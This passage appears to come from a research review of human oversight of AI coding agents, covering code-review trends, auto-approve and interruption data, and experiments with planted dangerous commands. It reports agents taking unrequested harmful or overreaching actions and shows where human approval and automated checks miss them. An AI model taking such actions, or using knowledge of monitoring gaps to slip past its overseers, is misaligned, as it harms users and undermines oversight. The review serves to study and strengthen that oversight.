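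In one analysis, silent approvals rose faster than commented reviews after each reviewer first used AI, which might suggest that people who delegate also become quicker to approve. But the analysis accounts for only one company-wide shift, in June 2025. If the number of changes kept growing, someone who first used AI in October would probably have given more silent approvals that winter even without using it. The date of first use also marks when the reviewer began writing with AI, and the code they reviewed may already have been AI-written for months by then.

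### What reverts and follow-up fixes miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. If thinner review had let many more defects through, people might have undone more changes.

The number of reverts still went up. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer submitted 1.4 times as many reverts as without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Customers are affected by the number of failures, so they may have seen more problems even if the revert rate stayed flat or fell.

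The study also found that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This figure doesn't measure how often AI-labelled changes were later undone, and it may mean only that developers rarely ask an AI to revert something.

Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than reverts, to 2.6 times their level without AI. The researchers could not tell whether these pull requests fixed old bugs or new ones from AI-written code. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise in the records.

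To look for new faults more directly, He and colleagues checked whether a developer submitted a bug fix to the same repository within a week of merging a change. Bug fixes followed AI-labelled changes more often than they followed other changes, but so did new features, apparently because the developers were busier in general. Subtracting the difference for features left a gap of 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

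This test would probably miss a moderate rise in defects. About 45% of all changes had a bug fix by the same author within a week, so most of these fixes were presumably unrelated to the earlier change. The test also omits repairs by colleagues. And because it compares AI-labelled changes with others in the same month, it cannot detect a problem that affects both, such as overloaded reviewers missing more defects in everyone's code.

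He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out slower or less visible damage. That is a fair reading, because a severe collapse would probably have shown up in reverts, while a steady increase in security holes or code that nobody understands might not have.

### Whether automated reviewers could make up the difference

Automated reviewers might have caught enough errors to compensate for the lost human reviews. Suppose that human and automated reviewers each catch half of the defects in the changes they examine, and that they miss defects independently. About 50% of defects would escape with the company's initial review coverage, compared with about 38% with its final coverage, because many more changes have an automated review. The human catch rate would have to fall to 25% for the escape rate to return to nearly its old level.

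Even in the favourable case, about 2.4 times as many defects would escape, because there are 3.1 times as many changes. Whether this is worse depends on how much the additional software is worth.

The assumed catch rate for the automated reviewer is realistic for early 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source changes, each containing a bug that a human later confirmed. A catch counted only if the reviewer named the bug among its five most serious findings. The best model from February caught 47.7% of the bugs, and the best from July caught 71.9%. The July model also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge, so AI reviewers can catch errors that got past the original review.

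They scored up to 25.5% lower on companies' private code, partly because more of the bugs could not be recognised from the changed lines alone. They also had more trouble with large changes. Both weaknesses matter at the company with the doubling target, because its code is private and its AI-labelled changes were about 56% larger than the others.

The assumption that the two reviewers miss defects independently may be too generous. Yang and colleagues saw AI reviewers accept misleading descriptions of a change, which could mislead a human as well. An AI author and an AI reviewer may share even more errors. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of automated review sponsored the survey, but the figure suggests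 that the company's approach is not unusual.

In an example from Lijo's model, an automated reviewer that halves the share of defective changes from 10% to 5% reduces the optimal human checking time from 12.3 minutes to 8.9. Skipping the human check makes sense only if fewer than 0.85% of changes are still defective. Catching half of all defects falls far short of that for an average change, but it could be enough for changes that were unlikely to be defective in the first place.

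Meta selects changes on roughly this basis. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates each change's risk, excludes sensitive code, and lets an AI reviewer approve only what remains. The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. These were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

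Most of that difference could come from how the changes were selected. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, even if nobody reviewed either group. The low incident rate is good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes, but it does not show that the AI reviewer catches as many errors as a person would.

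Even an automated reviewer that caught every bug would not fully replace human review. Newman and colleagues list sharing knowledge and responsibility for the code among the purposes of review. Half of the developers they asked said that reviewing had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed. Counting reverts does not measure this loss. If people learn less from the code they review, they may find it harder to spot errors in later changes, including those that still reach a human reviewer.

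## The same reviewers and users followed over time

Company-wide averages cannot show whether individual reviewers changed. Researchers can compare each person with their own earlier behaviour using GitHub's public history of code reviews or, in principle, the logs AI companies keep of how customers use their agents.

The researchers only observed what people did, so the agents' quality could change at the same time.

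### Four hundred reviewers of agents' pull requests

Yu and colleagues studied 400 people who each reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub at least ten times between January and July 2025. The reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents, including Copilot, Devin and Codex, in repositories with at least 100 stars. The 400 people submitted 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 per person.

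The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones, an increase of 6.7 percentage points. They also sorted the reviews into ten equal groups, or deciles, from people's earliest reviews to their latest:

| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
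| Approvals (%) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Requests for changes (%) | 11.2 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 points between the first and tenth deciles. This is the same trend as the 6.7-point rise between the halves, measured between its two ends. Approvals average 29.3% over the first five deciles and 36.7% over the last five, a difference of 7.4 points, which is close to the 6.7-point rise. The decile figures include only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers by two of the same researchers.

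Yu and colleagues report that requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the first half to 5.6% in the second. They give the same figures for the first and tenth deciles, so one pair is probably a mistake. Averaging the deciles suggests a smaller fall between the halves, from about 9% to 7%.

Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half of their reviews, 28% less often, and 20% at the same rate. Many of these individual changes are probably due to chance. Someone with 17 reviews has eight or nine in each half, so one extra approval changes their rate by about 12 points. But the average rise across all 400 people is much too consistent to be due to chance.

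Reviewers also left fewer comments on particular lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first decile to 0.79 in the tenth. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* finds that the comments themselves hardly changed. Their average length stayed between 16 and 20 words, and they referred to specific pieces of code and asked for specific changes about as often as before.

Yu and colleagues timed each review from the opening of the pull request, so the rise in median latency from 3.9 to 13.5 hours may partly reflect earlier rounds of revision on the same change. They suggest that reviewers had accumulated a backlog or had begun to give agents' work lower priority.

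### What the controls rule out

Greater leniency in general is not a good explanation for the rise in approvals of agents' work, because approvals of human-written work fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved agents' work in 30.7% of reviews and people's work in 37.8%. By June, the approval rate for human-written work had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' work.

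This comparison does not rule out the possibility that agents improved, since better code from agents would also raise approvals of their work and leave approvals of people's work unchanged. It also does not follow the same individuals over time. Of the 728 people who reviewed both kinds of work, only 26 had enough reviews of agents' work in both the earlier and later months for such a comparison.

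Smaller changes do not explain why reviewers approved more either, because the median agent pull request had about as many changed lines in later months as in earlier ones. But changes of the same length can contain very different numbers of mistakes.

The third control separates experience from calendar time. If every agent had improved in May, approvals would have risen for new and experienced reviewers alike. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. More experience predicted more approvals for 65% of the reviewers. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for the date. The researchers conclude that calendar time contributed little.

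That conclusion is shaky. A reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and a person with 17 reviews provides very little information for separating their effects. The researchers also don't say whether they put the two coefficients on the same scale. If they counted experience in reviews and time in days, −0.007 would add up to −0.7 over 100 days, which is about the size of the effect of six more reviews but in the opposite direction. A better test would compare people who started at different times. In June, for example, someone reviewing their first agent pull request and someone reviewing their fiftieth were seeing work from the same versions of the agents.

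When the agents are considered separately, the increase was clear only for Copilot, where approvals rose by 9.1 points (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3). Approvals rose by 3.8 points for Devin, which could have been chance, and changed little for Codex and Cursor, which had far fewer repeat reviewers. Among people who reviewed work from several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, and not just one agent, but they note that all four agents received updates in 2025.

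Even if a study perfectly separated experience from calendar time, changes in how people review could have another explanation. Many people who review an agent's pull request requested it themselves. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in the average project, the person who had invoked the agent was the only human to examine 40% of its merged pull requests. After twenty attempts, that person has probably learned which tasks the agent does well and how to describe them. The agent's code would then improve as the reviewer gained experience, even if the agent never changed.

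### Habituation or calibrated trust

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned that agents deserved more trust, they had too much work, or they became habituated and inspected less after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload. They argue mainly that reviewers with calibrated trust would have approved more but inspected just as thoroughly, whereas these reviewers approved more and wrote fewer comments.

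But in Lijo's model, calibrated trust means checking a better agent less, and its reviewers would also have fewer faults to comment on.

The fall in comments may mostly reflect the rise in approvals, because reviewers usually have less to write when they approve a change than when they want something fixed. If approvals contained no comments and every other review contained as many as before, the rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would reduce comments per review by 20%, almost the whole observed fall of 22%. Real approvals do contain some comments, so the true contribution is smaller. This overlap also weakens another piece of evidence in the study, that the people whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

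The evidence about workload is weak too. The study did not measure how many pull requests each person had waiting, and longer latency was not reliably associated with approval. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that merge times in open-source projects lengthened between May 2025 and early 2026 for both human-written and agent-written changes. Some of the additional delay may therefore be unrelated to how people treated agents.

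Among reviews that either approved a pull request or requested changes, approvals rose from 71% in the first decile to 88% in the tenth. Suppose again that a reviewer catches 80% of defective changes and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. By a rough calculation, her approvals would rise this much if the share of defective changes fell from about 32% to 9%. If the agents had not improved and her false alarm rate had stayed the same, her catch rate would have had to fall from 80% to 26%. Either change would be very large for seven months, so a mixture of the two seems more likely. Some reviewers may also have started to ask for changes in ordinary comments instead of formal requests, which would mean that less had changed than these figures suggest.

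Part of the increase could also come from reviewers becoming less suspicious of agents' work after being too suspicious at first. Agents' pull requests started the year with lower approval rates than people's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially had less trust in AI-written pull requests. If reviewers were rejecting sound work because an agent had written it, learning to approve it would be an improvement. However, the survey relies on self-reported trust, so it cannot show whether the initial suspicion was excessive.

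Habituation is still plausible, and laboratory research on automation gives some reason to expect it. But Yu and colleagues show only that experienced reviewers approved more and commented less. To show that oversight had eroded, they would have needed to know whether more faults got through. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* acknowledges that better agents could explain the rise and says that defects found after merging would be the cleanest test, but AIDev does not include them.

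### Why studies of public records disagree

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found a trend that seems to contradict the one above. They collected the full history of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written pull requests. The researchers say projects moved from merging agents' work unchecked to reviewing it much as they review people's work.

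Both trends can be real, because a project may start requiring someone to look at every change an agent makes while the people who look become quicker to approve. The trend in unreviewed changes also isn't based on following individuals over time. It comes largely from a minority of projects, since the median project left almost none of its agents' merged changes unreviewed in any month.

The same records can also give opposite answers depending on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by which people had taken part in the review, then averaged the results across projects:

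| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and 66% of the agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48% of the human-written ones. If the agent counts only as a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the agents' share drops to 25%. The first count is more relevant for judging whether anyone read code that no human had written. The second is more useful for judging whether a colleague would have noticed a mistaken assumption in the original instructions.

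The choice of repositories matters just as much. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same AIDev dataset as Yu and colleagues. In repositories where the dataset included both agent and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing nearly the same share of each, 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Across all 33,596 pull requests by agents, only 16% had visible human participation, which on its own would look like neglect. Another 23% had been reviewed only by AI, and 61% had no recorded review.

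The overall figure is therefore low in large part because of where agents submit their work. The researchers also counted silent approvals as no review, because they could not distinguish them from changes that nobody had opened. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues looked only at merged changes, which is another reason their shares differ.

Comparing work within the same repository can reverse a result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines pull requests that change the files used to set up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of those from agents whose involvement was not disclosed and 78.9% of those from people. But within the same repository, after adjusting for size, month and the tool involved, the agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's.

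For example, suppose a permissive project merges 95% of people's changes and 91% of agents', while a strict one merges 60% and 56%. Agents do worse in each project, but if they send 90% of their changes to the permissive one and people send half of theirs there, the combined merge rate is 87.5% for agents and 77.5% for people.

A higher merge rate for people does not necessarily mean that reviewers trusted them more, because merge rates also reflect who is allowed to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people in five repositories, where maintainers merged 41% of the agents' and 80% of the people's. When someone other than the author had approved the pull request, the rates were nearly the same, at 95% for agents and 96% for people. Much of the overall gap came from pull requests without that approval. Of these, 12% of the agents' were merged, compared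 with 61% of the people's, which were usually merged by their own authors.

Measures of reviewing effort disagree as well. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that half of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. A project with many trivial agent changes that nobody discusses and a few difficult ones that take several rounds could produce both results.

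Duma and colleagues classified 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written pull requests. They treat these instructions separately from direct review. Some of them show that the reviewer found a fault, as when she tells the agent to add a missing ownership check, but many only ask the agent to rerun a test. Excluding them all would therefore understate how much checking reviewers did, and counting them all would overstate it.

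*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied AI as the reviewer instead of the author. It followed 207 projects and 1.02 million pull requests from before the first AI reviewer to the period when AI agents took part. In projects that quickly adopted agents as reviewers, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand changed lines. In projects that had adopted simpler AI reviewers early and heavily, the time did not change significantly.

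The study also counted warning signs of poor review, such as missing context or very large changes. These signs were more common when AI took part, mainly because one rule flags any reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An automated reviewer assigned to every change will be flagged even if it catches every bug. The increase may indicate a narrower range of opinions, but it is not evidence that more bugs got through.

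In two common review patterns that involved AI agents, the agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of pull requests by posting a summary, and a person then replied with a single short comment. One wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. That person had at least tried to reproduce the bug, which a count of comments would not show. A reviewer who starts with a favourable summary may be less likely to look for what it left out, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure this.

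### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code, a coding agent, to analyse how people supervise it while it works and how this changes as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking for permission, in about 20% of their sessions. Those with around 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%.

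More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. Anthropic attributes the difference to newcomers checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

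Anthropic grouped all users by the number of sessions they had completed, rather than following a fixed group from their first session to their 750th. These results may therefore reflect which users stayed rather than changes in individual behaviour. For example, 100 new users might include 20 who always use auto-approve and 80 who never do. If all 20 of the first group keep using the product but only 30 of the second do, the auto-approve rate rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

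The people who reached 750 sessions were unusual. The analysis covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, in February 2026, so these people must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends.

Default settings also exaggerate the change. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so a new user who disliked prompts from the start would look cautious until she found the setting that turned them off. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that the rise in interruptions may have come from experienced users taking on harder tasks.

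The tasks changed during this period. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Users also succeeded more often. A person may reasonably interrupt an agent less when it drafts a report than when it repairs a database, and supervise both tasks less closely if the agent has improved.

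Better models are a good explanation for the growth in auto-approve, since the most experienced users necessarily did many of their sessions later, when newer models were available. But better models probably don't explain the growth in interruptions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If better models had been the only change among customers, their interruptions should have fallen too.

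### Lost vigilance or a different way of supervising

The rise in interruptions makes it less likely that people auto-approved more because they had stopped paying attention. A user has to follow the agent to some extent to stop it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight and that some are actively monitoring the agent.

It is less clear that users are watching for errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. A user can interrupt often for these reasons and still miss a dangerous command.

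Part of the rise may also come from longer turns. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people who showed expert knowledge of their task set off about 12 actions with each prompt, and novices about five. The study compared people by knowledge of the subject, not experience with the tool, but experienced users may well give longer tasks too. If their turns also grew from five actions to 12, an increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would be a decrease from 1% to 0.75% of actions.

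Anthropic also reports auto-approval and interruptions as separate trends, so the people who turned off prompts may not be the ones who interrupted more. If all sessions were equally long, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with auto-approve and only 1% without it for the shift from 20% to 40% of sessions using auto-approve to raise the average from 5% to 9% on its own. A gap that large seems unlikely, so harder tasks, longer turns or a greater readiness to step in probably contributed to the increase.

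*SWE-chat* (2026) independently analyses logs from people using coding agents on real projects. Its Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and these rates were stable over time. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because an overall rate can stay stable while newcomers and experienced users differ. Users also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, mostly when the agent had finished a turn, so interruptions are only a small part of how people supervise agents.

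The same logs show that frequent objections are not enough to keep security vulnerabilities out of code. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they shared the writing with it, but the agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 in shared sessions and 0.12 where people wrote the code themselves. The agent-written sessions may have involved different projects and less skilled programmers, so the extra vulnerabilities were not necessarily due to worse supervision.

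People also appear to supervise agents less on complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents with Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one becomes impractical. That is a good reason to check differently, but it does not show that the remaining checks are sufficient.

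### Why users approve prompts and reject plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth rejecting.

Users can also keep prompts out of the record by creating rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had such a rule, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run, so many risky commands would have stopped producing prompts along with the safe ones. If users had exempted only safe commands, the remaining prompts would have been riskier on average, and a careful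 user would have approved fewer of them. The 97% figure doesn't measure how people would have judged the actions they no longer saw.

Users may have good reason to reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who cares mainly about the goal can sensibly read the plan closely and pay less attention to each command. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to refine it, and little work is lost because the agent has not started. The thirteenfold difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users are thirteen times as attentive to plans.

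However, reading the plan carefully does not protect against a mistake that appears only later. A plan to tidy up old files may be reasonable, while the command the agent eventually proposes deletes the wrong directory. Repeated approval prompts are a poor safeguard against such mistakes if people stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that attention also falls as prompts accumulate within a session, and that developers who watch and interrupt agents read approval requests less closely. They leave both hypotheses for future studies, but if the second is right, watching the agent would partly replace reading its requests instead of adding to it.

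Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people interpret these numbers. In February it used them to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action, and in August to support an automated check that replaces most prompts. Both conclusions favour a product that can work longer without stopping. The company disclosed several of the confounds itself, and warned in its February report that the results might not apply in fields other than software, where checking an agent's work can require as much expertise as doing it.

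The August article compares harm in real use among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The figures show that people sometimes let serious mistakes through, but not how many others they stopped, so Anthropic also ran an experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command.

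## Experiments that plant errors in an agent's work

To find out how often people stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

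Testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out every combination:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Adding a tester's judgement to the check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

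Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%, and still approved about five out of six.

### How far the testers resemble ordinary users

Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the catch rate could have fallen from 17% to 5% partly because different kinds of testers saw the command early and late. People who read every prompt get through fewer of them, so those who have answered 50 may mostly be fast clickers. If careful testers always caught 25% of dangerous commands and fast ones always caught 3%, the catch rate would still fall from 17% to 5% if careful testers made up 64% of the people who saw the command early and 9% of those who saw it late. Such a large difference between the two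 groups is unlikely, so attention probably did decline, but perhaps that explains only part of the fall.

The post also doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate, or how often they refused harmless prompts. Someone who refused one prompt in seven without reading any would also have caught 14% of the dangerous commands. The testers probably did better than chance. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code's users do, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent but were strongly inclined to approve. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the result could come from a few people who read every prompt or from many who each read an occasional one.

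Testers had little reason to be careful. Wiping a folder does no lasting damage in an environment that exists only for a study, so a tester who realised this could sensibly approve the command. In Lijo's model, someone who loses nothing from an escaped error should not check at all. A developer working on her own company's database has more to lose and would probably catch more errors. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but it does not reliably measure how often they do so at work.

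Anthropic published the result while announcing that the automated check would become the default, so a low human catch rate helped its case. The choice of commands may also have helped, because Anthropic designed the check to block irreversible and destructive actions, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the check missed far more than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, partly because it did not monitor file edits. Simon Willison, an independent developer, pointed out that the check let 11% of the dangerous commands through even in Anthropic's own experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

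### Approval experiments with more frequent threats

Two independent experiments counted false alarms as well as misses, and their participants caught much more.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

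Participants may have noticed some of the planted errors and let them through because they didn't mind them. Of these 34 participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not asked for but might well appreciate. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so only someone who knows what the file contains can see the problem.

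The volunteers were divided equally among four displays. Some saw a conventional prompt with a short description, and others saw progressively more evidence:

| Experiment and display | Unsafe requests | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
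| The same, with the action's exact details | 6 of 12 | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, with a log of earlier steps | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, with the log's facts arranged around the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The difference between the last two displays could easily be due to chance, because only 20 people used each. With the last display, people were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones than with the conventional prompt (sensitivity was about 1.8 instead of 1.3) and more willing to refuse (the criterion was about 0.2 instead of 0.8). They also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

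The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, while many of the requests in the other experiment were dangerous only in context, so difficulty does not explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little. A more likely reason is that unsafe requests were much rarer in Anthropic's experiment, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. Its testers also had code to work on, while judging requests was the whole task in the other two. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor automation poorly when they have other work to do. None of the three experiments varied either factor separately. Hossain and colleagues warn that when violations are rare, as they usually are in real use, habituation becomes the main risk.

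Removing routine prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight of the required actions itself and showed them only the other ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved 46% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% among those who saw all 18. The difference could be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a long working day.

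### Silent defects in code that passes its checks

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people catch mistakes after a coding agent has finished its work. Each of the 36 participants used an agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. The silent defect passed the automated checks, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or writing a suitable test. The visible failure did not pass the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem.

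The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. They logged everything participants typed, ran or asked the agent, while smart glasses recorded gaze and a watch recorded pulse.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. This average depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. In the hardest task, the function was supposed to merge only overlapping class times but also merged back-to-back classes, and 1 of 12 participants fixed it. In the easiest, the function ignored refunds when it added up members' bills, and 9 of 12 fixed it.

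More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably better or worse at catching defects than people who rarely did, but with 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

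Two-thirds of the functions contained a defect, far more than a developer would expect from a good agent today, which may have made participants more suspicious than usual. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not deserve much effort, which would have made that participant less vigilant. The study does not report a false alarm rate, although it could have calculated one from the tasks with correct code.

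### Why active and confident reviewers missed defects

Almost all the participants did some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
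| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

Most failed attempts failed because the participant never checked anything relevant. Many reran the example that came with the task or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In the billing task, even a sensible test could miss the defect. Testing a cancelled charge would give the right answer, because the function handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the defect, because the function would show the full charge instead of a zero balance. In five attempts, participants produced evidence like this but did not realise what it meant.

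Keystroke rates and cursor movements were similar whether participants fixed the defect or missed it, but participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed it, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, so a manager who judged reviewers by keyboard activity might mistake the most careful ones for idle.

Participants' confidence was almost as poor a guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In the first round, their self-rated confidence averaged 4.3 out of 5 when they had fixed it and 4.1 when they had missed it. It also averaged 4.1 on the back-to-back classes, which all but one participant got wrong. Participants fixed more defects in the second round, after seeing their first-round results, but their average confidence hardly changed.

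One reason may be that people based their confidence on the checks, which a silent defect passes by definition. One participant said he assumed his solution was correct because the tests passed. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers at work also treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

Seeing the agent fail might reduce this confidence, but any effect seems to have been brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. If suspicion does fade after one good result, occasional failures will do little to keep people alert, because even an agent with a 10% error rate produces an average of nine sound outputs between failures.

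### Wrong answers from an agent that browses the web

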